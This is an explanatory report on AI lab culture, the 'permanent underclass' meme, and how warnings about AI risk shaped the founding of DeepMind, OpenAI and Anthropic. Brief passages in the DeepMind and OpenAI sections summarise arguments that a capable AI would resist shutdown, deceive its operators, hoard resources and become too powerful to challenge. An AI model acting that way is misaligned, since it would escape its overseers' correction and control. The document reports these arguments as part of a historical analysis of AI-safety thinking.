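Nobody seems to have published figures on how many lab employees listen to any of these shows. A podcast's total audience doesn't help much, because a few thousand developers would barely change it. Recruits are slightly easier to trace. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Sun for 80,000 Hours, said the organization sees many people who want jobs at AI companies so they can influence how the technology develops. So some future developers do listen to career advice from people who worry about AI, but it is hard to say how many would have applied anyway.

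### Parties, houses and conferences

In San Francisco, people talk about the AI industry outside the office too. In a steam room, Sun once overheard a debate about buying AI chips. At a book club, a young man confessed that his OpenAI bonus would bring him only an extra $300,000, because he had missed the $1 million tier. These stories show how hard it would be for a developer to spend an evening away from the subject, or from news of what others earn, though neither shows anybody changing their mind about AI.

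Some gatherings are held to persuade AI employees. On February 25, 2026, several dozen AI employees and civil society advocates met to hear the Democratic pollster David Shor. He showed them that 79% of voters worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, and that 72% worried that AI would lower wages for people like them. The evening was also a fundraiser for a campaign to get Democratic politicians to talk about AI and jobs, so Shor was presenting these findings to employees whose donations he wanted. Sun doesn't report how many of them gave.

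Conferences bring in people from outside San Francisco. A reporter from The Information, a technology news site, attended the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July 2026. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued there that researchers need not fear for their jobs, because AI lacks the creativity for major breakthroughs and would leave them to think up hypotheses. The reporter still sensed anxiety in other sessions. Researchers asked Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, how close the company was to AI that could develop its own successors. University researchers may have no other chance to ask someone who might know.

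Other conferences keep discussions private so that people can speak frankly. Sun told the political scientist Rory Truex, in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, that she attended an off-the-record AI conference of rationalists in Berkeley. She said that at the opening session, the organizers warned everyone that journalists were present and put a picture of her badge on the screen. Off-the-record rules let lab employees admit doubts in front of rivals, but they also leave no public record of some of the conversations most likely to change a developer's mind.

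The evidence on shared houses is thinner still. New York Magazine's *The AI Kids Take San Francisco* describes young startup founders living and working together in "hacker houses". In it, a veteran of the dot-com boom compares their fervor to a boys' Christian camp, except that "they're creating the God". Applying this description of founders to the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic would be a guess. In *The Foothills Of Bay Area House Party*, a satirical post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a guest has joined a Buddhist sect that extinguishes the introspective self and so far has him picking startups. Because the post is satire, it is evidence only of what its readers will recognize as a joke.

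Spending so much time together may lead developers to make the same mistakes. Sun thinks most people in the industry overestimate how easily AI will automate other jobs, because software is the only job many of them have had. Programming is unusually easy to automate because public code provides plenty of training data, most of what a programmer needs to know is inside the computer, and anyone can check whether a program runs. Nursing and sales differ in nearly all these respects. Sun also finds that her acquaintances in AI research look forward to infinite leisure on a universal basic income, an idea that polls badly among Americans, most of whom want to work.

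Parties may not be the cause of the first mistake, though. An engineer who has watched an AI take over her programming work could draw the same conclusion without talking to anyone. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare developers with similar jobs but different friends.

### What lab researchers told Jasmine Sun

The fullest account of what lab researchers think in private comes from Sun's interviews in 2026. Sun has a sociology degree from Stanford and spent four years as a product manager at the newsletter company Substack. She calls her work an "anthropology of disruption" and says she belongs to no camp in the AI debate. She held hour-long, off-the-record interviews with friends, acquaintances and strangers who worked as researchers at frontier labs, asking them about AI's effect on the world. For the Times essay, she also interviewed more than 50 researchers,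 economists and policy specialists over two and a half months.

Among other things, she asked researchers what advice they would give an ordinary American 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI. Almost everyone said they had no idea. The question is clever because someone can repeat a slogan about abundance for all and still have nothing to tell the teenager. The answers hardly varied with politics, and both libertarians and leftists expected AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years. It was also not uncommon for researchers to put the chance of AI killing everybody at about 10%.

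Sun then asked why they were building it. They said that they hoped to cure diseases and that a rival would build it anyway, and some added that they might as well secure their own share of the future.

Sun noticed that industry sources were gloomier off the record and "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic". Many work for companies that restrict what they may say in public, and some told her they wanted her to write about the danger to young workers because they couldn't. Their private answers are therefore more believable than a press release, but some sources were hoping for a particular story and may have chosen what to tell her to suit it.

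The interviews can't show how common any of these views are. Sun did not draw a random sample, and she gives no figure for "almost everyone". She meets people through San Francisco's social life, so she was less likely to interview researchers in London or those who rarely go out in the evenings. Nobody else can check what her interviewees said. She also didn't interview the same people before they joined a lab, so the results are equally consistent with people adopting these views at a lab and with people who already held them being more likely to join. And a researcher who expects mass unemployment may not know whether the idea came from a joke on X or from watching an AI do a week of their work in an afternoon.

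Sun also uses public statements to judge what executives believe. Altman and Amodei both softened their language about job losses as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. She infers that their earlier warnings were sincere, since they softened them when they needed to appeal to investors. But she told 80,000 Hours that in their early years the labs aimed their messages at technical recruits and private investors. Dramatic claims that would alarm a pension fund may have impressed those groups. The change of tone could equally mean that the executives became cautious about voicing sincere beliefs or that they told each audience what it wanted to hear.

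### "Permanent underclass"

The word "underclass" became common in the United States in the 1960s as a name for factory workers who lost out to automation. The new version rests on the argument that AI and robots will become able to do all human work at a lower price. Employers would then rent machines instead of hiring people, so a person with nothing to sell but labor couldn't earn a living. People who already own a lot could rent more machines and grow richer, while the rest could not catch up. Everyone would stay in the class they were in when the machines took over the work, so anyone who wants to be rich would have only a few years left to do so.

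In the summer of 2025, Sun's X timeline was full of jokes about escaping the "permanent underclass". She says few people literally believe in it, and most economists and AI experts don't expect it. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* sides with those experts, but the LessWrong post *A peek into the post-capitalist dystopia* treats the meme as slowly becoming reality. Amodei's January essay warned of an unemployed or very poorly paid "underclass", though the word is old enough that he may not have got it from X. When Sun asked Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, whether he expected a permanent underclass, he said it was a choice for society to make.

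A joke that nobody quite believes may still affect what people do. Walk (2025) took the title *It might not be true, but it is real* from a teacher's advice about the feelings of teenage girls, and thought it also applied to Sun's glossary. An engineer who gives the permanent underclass a 10% chance might also take a job at a lab as insurance, just as people insure their houses without believing that they will burn down.

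Sun has heard many young technology workers cite the meme as their reason for seeking such jobs. A friend at Berkeley told her that doctoral students there were choosing dissertation topics to suit the labs. She has also watched independent writers and policy advocates give up their work to join AI companies. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told her that people expect few chances to make money in the future, and that even someone with moral objections may take the job.

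### Would pay alone explain it?

AI companies pay very well, and people have always moved for money. In Sun's glossary, a venture capitalist tells her that her salary of $180,000 makes her lower class. A sceptic could say that "I have to escape the permanent underclass" just means "I want to be rich", and that people make the joke after they have decided to join an AI company, not before. The Information's report that labs are hiring away many professors of computer science, economics and even philosophy is some evidence for this. Sun describes the meme as a worry of people in their twenties, and tenured professors already have very secure jobs. If professors are leaving too, then pay, powerful computers and interesting work may be enough to attract people without the meme.

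Sun replies that an ordinary liking for money can't explain why so much talent flows into a few companies. But the pay is also unusual, so we would expect an unusual flow of talent under either explanation.

The two explanations also work together, because someone who believes that paid work will soon end has far more reason to accept a lab's high salary. Suppose an engineer can earn $200,000 a year at an ordinary company, or $500,000 a year at a lab for five years before going back to ordinary pay. Over a 30-year career, leaving aside taxes and investments, she would earn $6 million without the lab and $7.5 million with it, or 25% more. If she thinks that paid work will end in five years, she would expect to earn $1 million without the lab and $2.5 million with it, or 150% more, and the money would have to last for the rest of her life.

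Pay and the meme lead to different predictions about some choices. If a lab lets recruits choose between cash and shares of equal value, those who believe in the meme should prefer the shares, because they expect them to gain value as wages collapse. They should also be more likely to leave a doctorate unfinished to take a job, because they don't expect the same offer to be there in two years. The companies could check the first prediction against their own hiring records if they also asked recruits what they expect to happen to wages.

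Without such a test, the most likely explanation for most of the movement into the labs is pay. The meme more plausibly explains why people hurry, why they fixate on equity, and why some people with scruples accept offers they might otherwise have refused.

### "Doomer" and vice signaling

In her glossary, Sun writes that a "decel" or "doomer" is the lowest-status person in Silicon Valley. "Decel" is short for decelerationist and rhymes with "incel", an insult for sexually frustrated men. She attributes this contempt to three beliefs that the valley's quarreling factions share: technology drives progress, brilliant people need freedom from bureaucracy, and markets work better than anything else. Someone who asks the government to slow AI down seems to reject all three.

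Calling someone a "doomer" is also an attack on their character. People who use Silicon Valley slang praise those who are "high-agency", meaning they get what they want whatever stands in their way, and look down on "NPCs", named after the background characters in video games who only follow a script. A doomer is supposed to be low-agency, a pessimist who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. An engineer can therefore make a good argument for caution and still be dismissed as timid.

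People use the word "doomer" well beyond San Francisco. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, declared in August 2025 that the doomer narratives had been wrong. Lobbyists for the chipmaker Nvidia dismissed the case for export controls as "doomer science fiction", although one can support such controls out of concern about China without fearing an AI apocalypse. Sun says that Sacks and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen have also helped persuade American conservatives that caring about AI safety is much the same as supporting "woke" regulation.

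Vice signaling is when a person or company shows off a lack of scruples to win attention or admiration. Sun's examples are the startups Mechanize, which promises to automate all human labor, and Cluely, whose slogan is "Cheat on everything". Gizmodo's *The New Meta for Silicon Valley Startups Is Nihilism* adds Doublespeed, a venture-funded bot farm that openly aims to make a business of filling the internet with fake users. Lorenz (2025), in *Welcome to the age of Hard Tech*, sees a darker turn across the whole technology world.

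Investors have rewarded some of this. In *Building Cluely* (Kim, Torenberg and Lee, 2025), a podcast episode from Andreessen Horowitz, two of the firm's partners and Cluely's chief executive, Lee, celebrate the $15 million that Cluely raised in ten weeks. The episode's description praises "polarizing product drops" and presents Cluely's skill at going viral as its protection against competitors. The slogan therefore looks like advertising, which makes it weak evidence that Cluely's staff admire cheating. Mechanize's founders, by contrast, have published a serious argument that full automation will come anyway and that the only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so.

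Sun's evidence that such labels and slogans put young people off safety work is weaker than her evidence about the permanent underclass. Many people have told her they took a lab job to escape the underclass, but she gives no example of anyone who turned down a safety job for fear of being called a doomer. A student who finds "Cheat on everything" appealing may never have considered a safety job.

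She also says that the stigma exists mainly among investors and startups, and is weaker at the labs, where many employees are doomers themselves. Technical safety research has funding and respected advocates such as Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped make modern AI possible. It also serves the companies' interests, because a model that does what its makers intend is easier to sell. Qureshi likewise describes technical safety work as more insulated from the label.

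People who worry about AI and work outside the labs have less protection. According to Sun, journalists and policy specialists mock anyone who talks about existential risk because they suspect such people of spreading the AI companies' hype, which is the opposite of the investors' reason. Senior media figures have told her that journalists on a fellowship for AI reporting are "Anthropic shills". Jobs outside the labs also pay much less. So a young person who fears AI may be most comfortable working on the problem at an AI company.

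## Did warnings about AI help to found the companies that build it?

Before starting their companies, the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all heard that advanced AI might be catastrophic. Sebastian Mallaby interviewed about 100 AI insiders for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), his biography of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, part of the *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, he said that every early lab began with people saying they mustn't destroy humanity. Some people in AI safety suspect that their warnings backfired by persuading others to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

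The founders had heard the claim that such machines are possible together with the claim that they are dangerous. A person can be excited by the possibility and worry about the danger later or never. Knowing the people who gave the warnings is therefore only the first of the four links.

### DeepMind

Eliezer Yudkowsky is now probably the best-known person arguing that AI will kill everyone, but as a teenager in the 1990s he wrote about the singularity and wanted it to come as soon as possible. The singularity is the point at which machines smarter than people start to improve themselves and the future becomes unpredictable. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to build such a machine. Within a few years he decided that it would probably be lethal unless its builders first worked out how to give it good goals. Peter Thiel, an investor and PayPal co-founder, became one of the institute's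 main donors, and from 2006 the institute helped run an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Mallaby describes the Summit's crowd as "on the borderline between visionary and weirdo".

Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, knew this world well, but Yudkowsky apparently didn't draw him into AI. Legg told TIME that he was working as a software engineer when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a largely cheerful book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It led him to forecast a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and he took the forecast seriously enough to start a doctorate in 2003. According to a summary of Mallaby's book on the website tianpan.co (2026), his thesis ended with a warning that a capable machine would resist being switched off, because it couldn't reach its goal once it was off, and that for similar reasons it would deceive its operators and hoard resources. In 2011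 Legg called AI his "number one risk for this century". He may have got some of this fear from Yudkowsky, who had been making similar arguments for years, but his ambition seems to have come from Kurzweil.

The warnings had even less to do with Hassabis's decision to build AI. Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that Hassabis read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in his late teens and became convinced that computers would one day do whatever a brain can do. Hassabis also loves *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy who saves humanity from aliens, and gave it to his wife so that she would understand him better. When Ferriss asked whether Hassabis would have built DeepMind without that novel, Mallaby said that he "would've done AI anyway", because he had wanted to build superintelligence since he was about 17 and didn't read the novel until he was about 30.

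The novel may still have affected how Hassabis pictured the job. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the biography, quotes Mallaby on a plan Hassabis occasionally returned to, for elite scientists to build safe superintelligence together at a secluded research center. Mallaby calls it a mash-up of Ender's space station and the Manhattan Project.

Warnings are more likely to have influenced DeepMind's funding. Hassabis and Legg went to the Singularity Summit in 2010 to look for an investor, and accounts differ on how they found one. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, stresses that Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel. Jasmine Sun, citing Mallaby's book, told 80,000 Hours that the money came because Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm Founders Fund, was personally convinced, while Thiel and other investors thought the idea was crazy.

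The two versions can be reconciled. Millicosm's *Book Review* shows that Mallaby also includes the introduction: Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who then introduced both men to Thiel. Hassabis won Thiel's attention with a remark about the balance between the bishop and the knight in chess, and pitched the company at Thiel's house the next day. Mallaby told Ferriss that Thiel was interested but kept his distance, while Nosek adored Hassabis and overcame the partners' objections to a company in London. Sun's version therefore exaggerates Thiel's doubts, at least for 2010. According to *Book review*, Thiel was comfortable with the first investment partly because it was so unfashionable, but by late 2012 he refused to invest more because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. Most likely, Yudkowsky made the introduction, Thiel was willing to invest and Nosek pushed the deal through.

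Founders Fund paid $2 million for half of DeepMind. Mallaby says that Hassabis had no alternative, because nobody else was willing to invest in an AI startup whose first product was more than a decade away. If so, DeepMind might not have survived without the people around the Summit. But nothing in these accounts suggests that Thiel or Nosek invested because they feared AI. Nosek was looking for the next Elon Musk, and Thiel liked contrarian bets and founders with a mission. Yudkowsky gave DeepMind an introduction and a conference where people took AGI seriously.

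Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a better example of an investor moved by warnings, because Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded him of the danger. But he was a minor investor in DeepMind. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he pointed out that he had no part in the first funding round. His fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

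Thiel now dismisses the warnings. In a 2025 lecture reported by Gizmodo, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He may have changed his mind since 2010, or he may always have given money to bring about the singularity and only tolerated the worries about it.

### OpenAI

Musk, who had also taken money from Thiel's firm, heard one of his first warnings about AI from Hassabis. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Musk was boasting about Mars as a refuge if anything went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow people there. After a long silence, Musk said that he wanted to do AI too. Mallaby was telling the story for laughs and wasn't in the room, but if it is roughly right, the warning persuaded Musk, and his first response was to want to build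 AI himself. He took a small stake in DeepMind and in early 2014 tried to buy the whole company. Hassabis sold it to Google instead, for about $650 million, because Musk had no serious computing power.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* that July. He argued that a machine could be far more intelligent than people and still pursue a goal that we would find worthless. Almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off. If it improved quickly enough, the first such machine might become too powerful for any rival to challenge, so people would have to learn to control it before they built it. Bostrom wanted developers to be careful and to cooperate, but readers who accepted that the first machine might become that powerful also had a reason to care who built it.

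In August 2014, Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He had already tried to buy DeepMind by then, so the book did not start his interest in AI, but it may have strengthened his fears. In February 2015, Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He praised the book as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

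Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit Musk filed in 2024 claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission as a nonprofit, has made public emails the two men exchanged in 2015. In May of that year, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that somebody other than Google should therefore do it first. The email is unusually good evidence because Altman recorded an alternative, stopping AI, and his reason for rejecting it.

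The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes what followed. In June, Altman proposed a lab that would build the first general AI, spread its benefits widely and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk answered, "Agree on all." In October, Altman suggested a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November, Musk wrote that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". He also wanted to call the lab Freemind, to contrast it with what he saw as DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Writing privately, both men described the danger as a reason to build.

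At the trial, Musk gave a simpler explanation. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he testified, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). The word means someone who favors humans over future digital beings. Musk said he had asked Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. By Musk's account, quoted in Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026), Page gave the plainly successionist answer "that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives".

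The quarrel probably happened, but Musk was recalling it a decade later, in a case he wanted to win. Roytburg dates the conversation to 2015, while Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson places it at a birthday party in 2013. If it happened after June 2015, it can't have prompted a plan that Musk had already accepted. If it was in 2013, it may help explain why he tried to keep DeepMind away from Google, but he didn't help found a rival until two years later.

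OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and that his complaints were "sour grapes". Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) reports that the jurors unanimously found the suit barred by the statute of limitations, so they did not have to choose between this account and Musk's. According to Michigan Public (2026), the May 18 decision therefore did not address whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its mission. The trial exhibits are better evidence of why OpenAI exists than the verdict is.

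Some of the exhibits suggest that Musk also wanted to be in charge. In September 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit company, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", and one draft of the ownership table gave him 51.2%. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, and that it would therefore be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. Mallaby thinks that Musk wanted to be the dominant industrialist of the century. Ambition and fear are hard to separate here, because someone who believes that AGI will decide the future has more reason to want to control it.

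The warnings were also useful for hiring. While drafting OpenAI's announcement in December 2015, Musk told Altman that its "whole point" was to attract top talent, and he admitted in his draft that the pay was low compared with other offers. Sutskever left Google to join, and Mallaby says the founders wrote in emails that he agreed Google wasn't virtuous. To make up for the lower pay, OpenAI could offer a chance to keep AGI out of the wrong hands. Nobody has shown how many of its first researchers came for that reason.

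### Altman's joke about Yudkowsky

In February 2023, Altman posted on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky in this post, which people often quote as a confession. Yudkowsky wanted companies to stop building AGI, and the post told him that he had done more than anyone to bring it about. Altman also had an interest in suggesting that his company's best-known critic had helped inspire its founders.

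Some of the claims in Altman's jibe are better supported than others. Altman had no part in DeepMind's first funding round, but Hagey's and Mallaby's accounts support what he said about it. He was certainly present at the decision to start OpenAI. The passages quoted above from his emails with Musk don't mention Yudkowsky, but Bostrom's book drew heavily on Yudkowsky's ideas, and the second of Altman's 2015 blog posts on AI thanks Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, for reading drafts. So the ideas did reach Altman, mostly through other people. Only Altman's word supports the stronger claim that Yudkowsky was "critical" to the decision. Sutskever and the engineers who built the models have a better claim than Yudkowsky to having done "more than anyone else".

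### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders, who came from OpenAI and started their company in 2021, had well-documented connections to effective altruism. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, granted OpenAI $30 million. The foundation's public notes on the grant disclosed that Dario Amodei was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with its head, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Both Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works. According to The Verge, an email from the Musk case describes Karnofsky as "irked" in 2017 by OpenAI's plans for a for-profit company and as possibly offering more money if it stayed a nonprofit. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term effective altruism, though that doesn't rule out her sharing the movement's beliefs.

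The founders have given several reasons for leaving OpenAI. Dario Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that his group believed more strongly than their colleagues that models would keep improving as they grew, and that making them safe would take more than making them larger. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own with people you trust. He denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was the cause. These are later recollections by a man who was competing with his former employer. They are consistent with both a disagreement about safety and the ordinary wish of capable people to run things themselves.

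Thiel and Nosek may have invested in DeepMind out of excitement, but Anthropic's early backers came largely from the movement that took the warnings most seriously. Tallinn, who had once held about 1% of DeepMind, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in 2021. The next year Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of effective altruism's largest donors and later convicted of fraud, invested about $500 million through his cryptocurrency business, roughly 70% of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first two rounds.

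Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and would probably have gone on building such models at OpenAI or elsewhere even without the warnings. The warnings therefore didn't necessarily bring them into AI, and may have done more to split an existing team than to create a new one.

| Company | Founders met the warnings | Believed them | Acted on them | Would otherwise have acted differently |
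|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Documented | Documented for Legg, inferred for Hassabis | Doubtful for the founding, since both men already wanted to build AI | Unlikely for the founders. Plausible for the money, which came through Yudkowsky's circle |
| OpenAI | Documented | Documented in private emails | Documented, but mixed with rivalry and ambition | Inferred |
| Anthropic | Documented | Documented | Partly documented, mostly by recollection | Inferred. The founders would probably have worked on AI anyway |

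### Would it have happened anyway?

People who think the warnings sped up AGI can trace most of what came later to an introduction at a conference in 2010, because each company led to the next. If Thiel's firm hadn't funded DeepMind, Google could not have bought it. Musk would not have resented losing his bid for DeepMind or feared an AGI lab at Google, so he and Altman might never have started OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders would have had no OpenAI to leave. Musk also helped Google find DeepMind by boasting to Page about his stake in it.

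The success of deep learning is the main reason to doubt that warnings about AI helped to found these companies. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition program from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, showed how well large neural networks could work, and companies began competing for researchers. By the end of that year Thiel already found AI too mainstream. Facebook soon opened its own lab and offered more than Google for DeepMind. In 2017 researchers at Google, not OpenAI, published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Sutskever saw what it could do on the day it appeared. He told Mallaby this was because he had been thinking about how to model sequences of data since his doctorate, a technical reason unrelated to Yudkowsky.

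Researchers can firmly believe that AI is dangerous and still keep working on it. *Book review* repeats Mallaby's account of an exchange between Hinton and Bostrom. Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

But people who funded deep learning weren't necessarily trying to build AGI. Legg told TIME that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leader of the field, had thought his forecast of human-level AI by 2028 "pretty crazy" until 2023. When Hassabis talked to Mark Zuckerberg about selling DeepMind to Facebook, Zuckerberg seemed to him just as excited about augmented reality and 3D printing as about AI. Without people who believed in the singularity, the same researchers might have spent the 2010s on photo tagging and translation, and AGI might have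 remained a subject that serious people avoided. OpenAI also bet on language models well before Google made them central to its strategy, so its existence probably affected the timing.

It is hard to say how much time the early investors saved. If AI was mainstream by late 2012, DeepMind's founders might have raised money then without Thiel, and his investment brought the company forward by about two years. It could have saved more time than that, because even after 2012 most of Thiel's partners wanted to know what the product was, and Hassabis could only answer that AGI would change every product. But the Summit's money was soon a small part of the total. Mallaby estimates that Google put almost $1 billion a year into DeepMind's research over the next decade, several hundred times the $2 million that Founders Fund had invested.

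Defenders of the warnings reply that AGI was coming anyway, and that the warnings at least put worried people in charge. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI did things that a company set up only to sell software would have had little reason to do. Hassabis made Google agree to an oversight committee before he would sell DeepMind. Legg led an AGI safety team and raised the risks with job applicants to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, says her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future. Altman planned for OpenAI's bylaws to require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

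These arrangements fared badly. Millicosm calls the oversight committee a complete failure, and it no longer exists. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended one of its meetings, at SpaceX, and later backed OpenAI. Mallaby writes that they used what they had heard there to double-cross Hassabis. A measure meant to keep AI safe thus helped to produce a competitor. According to *Book review*, OpenAI later rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic had in fact been holding its chatbot back out of caution.

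The founders' distrust of one another may have done as much as their fear of AI to create these companies. Hassabis had hoped that the best researchers would work together on a single project. But Musk didn't trust Google, Brockman and Sutskever didn't trust Musk, and Anthropic's founders preferred to pursue their own vision. If you believe that whoever builds AGI first will control the future, you need to trust that person a great deal, and few founders trusted anyone but themselves that much. Mallaby leans toward thinking a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer disagrees and thinks Altman and Musk started it for their own reasons.

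Facebook's AI lab is the closest comparison. Zuckerberg founded it in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who has always dismissed fears of an AI takeover. The lab had plenty of money and talent, but in its early years it wasn't organized around a race to AGI, and it had nothing like Legg's safety team. The lab that ignored the warnings was therefore both slower to pursue AGI and less worried about it, which gives some support to both sides. But one company proves little, and Facebook, unlike the others, had a huge business to serve.

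The warnings probably affected who tried to build AGI more than whether anyone tried. Together with the enthusiasm that came with them, they seem to have led to the first companies devoted to AGI being founded a few years earlier and in greater numbers. The weakest part of that estimate is the assumption about what Google would have done without DeepMind. Google's internal plans from 2013, before it bought DeepMind, would be better evidence on this than another founder's memoir.

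## Do public figures change minds inside the companies?

The founders of the frontier labs heard warnings about AI before they started their companies. Their employees, most of whom arrived much later, hear new ones every month from scientists, authors, politicians and former colleagues. Press coverage is a poor guide to which of these speakers change minds inside the labs. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the reach of several resignations. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million views, Jan Leike's on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Jacob Coxon's passed 100 million within days. These figures don't measure how many minds each post changed inside the labs. It is more useful to ask what developers did afterwards and whether they would have done it anyway.

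### Two insiders who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. According to Lichtenberg, he told The New York Times that he used to think general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner. He has put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%. In interviews that spring, he also gave a technical reason for changing his mind. He had spent years trying to make AI work more like the brain, assuming this would improve it. Large language models made him suspect that digital networks already had an advantage over brains, because many copies of one network can each learn something different and then share it.

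Arguments alone had not changed Hinton's mind. He had discussed the dangers with Nick Bostrom years earlier and carried on with his research. Yoshua Bengio gives a similar account. He had known the arguments for years but began to take them seriously in the months after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when he concluded that human-level AI might be much closer than he had assumed. He has also written that researchers find it hard to accept that their life's work might be harmful, so he may have had a motive for putting the arguments aside.

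Hinton and Bengio both say, in effect, that AI systems, rather than other people, persuaded them. But the arguments they had heard probably still mattered. Millions of people tried ChatGPT and were simply delighted, whereas Hinton and Bengio already knew why a machine more capable than people might be hard to control. When they revised their estimate of how soon it would arrive, they also had a reason to be afraid. If that is right, a warning may have most of its effect years after people hear it, when something happens that makes it seem relevant, and a check for results in the first month would miss this.

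Hinton's and Bengio's own statements had less visible effect inside the companies. Google went on building larger models, and no wave of resignations followed Hinton's. Bengio, who worked at a university, redirected his own research towards safety and later founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to continue it. Prestige bias might lead us to expect a larger effect, since few people in the field had more prestige. But Hinton and Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yann LeCun, who thought they were wrong, so a young researcher who wanted to follow an eminent scientist could find one on either side.

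### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a letter asking all AI labs to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gizmodo lists Bengio and Elon Musk among the letter's signatories. No frontier company paused, and Musk founded a new frontier company that year.

In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. TIME reported that Hinton signed it, as did Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of the three leading labs. Signing was easy because the statement committed them to nothing. Altman's signature, at least, also didn't show that anyone had persuaded him, since he had already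 blogged about the danger in 2015.

The statement may have made it easier for employees to talk about extinction, because their own chief executive had now done so. There is less evidence that it changed what the companies did. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced a team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control superintelligence, but only the timing suggests a link. The team lasted little more than ten months. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

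### A book, an encyclical and two senators

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if any company or country builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, it will kill everyone, so governments must stop all of them. They wrote the book more for the public and politicians than for AI developers, but developers almost certainly knew about it.

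In July 2026 more than a thousand lab employees signed an open letter about slowing AI down, and 70 of them added public comments. These comments, which *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copies in full, are a good place to look for the influence of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. None of them mentions the book, Yudkowsky, Soares, Hinton or Bengio.

Some of the comments do sound like the book. Michael Tontchev, an engineer at Meta, compared facing a superintelligence to playing chess against one: "You will just lose." Yudkowsky has used chess to make this point for years. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Either may have read the book, heard its arguments secondhand, or worked it out alone. The signatories were also addressing the US government, and citing Yudkowsky,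 who wants to ban their work, might not have helped their case.

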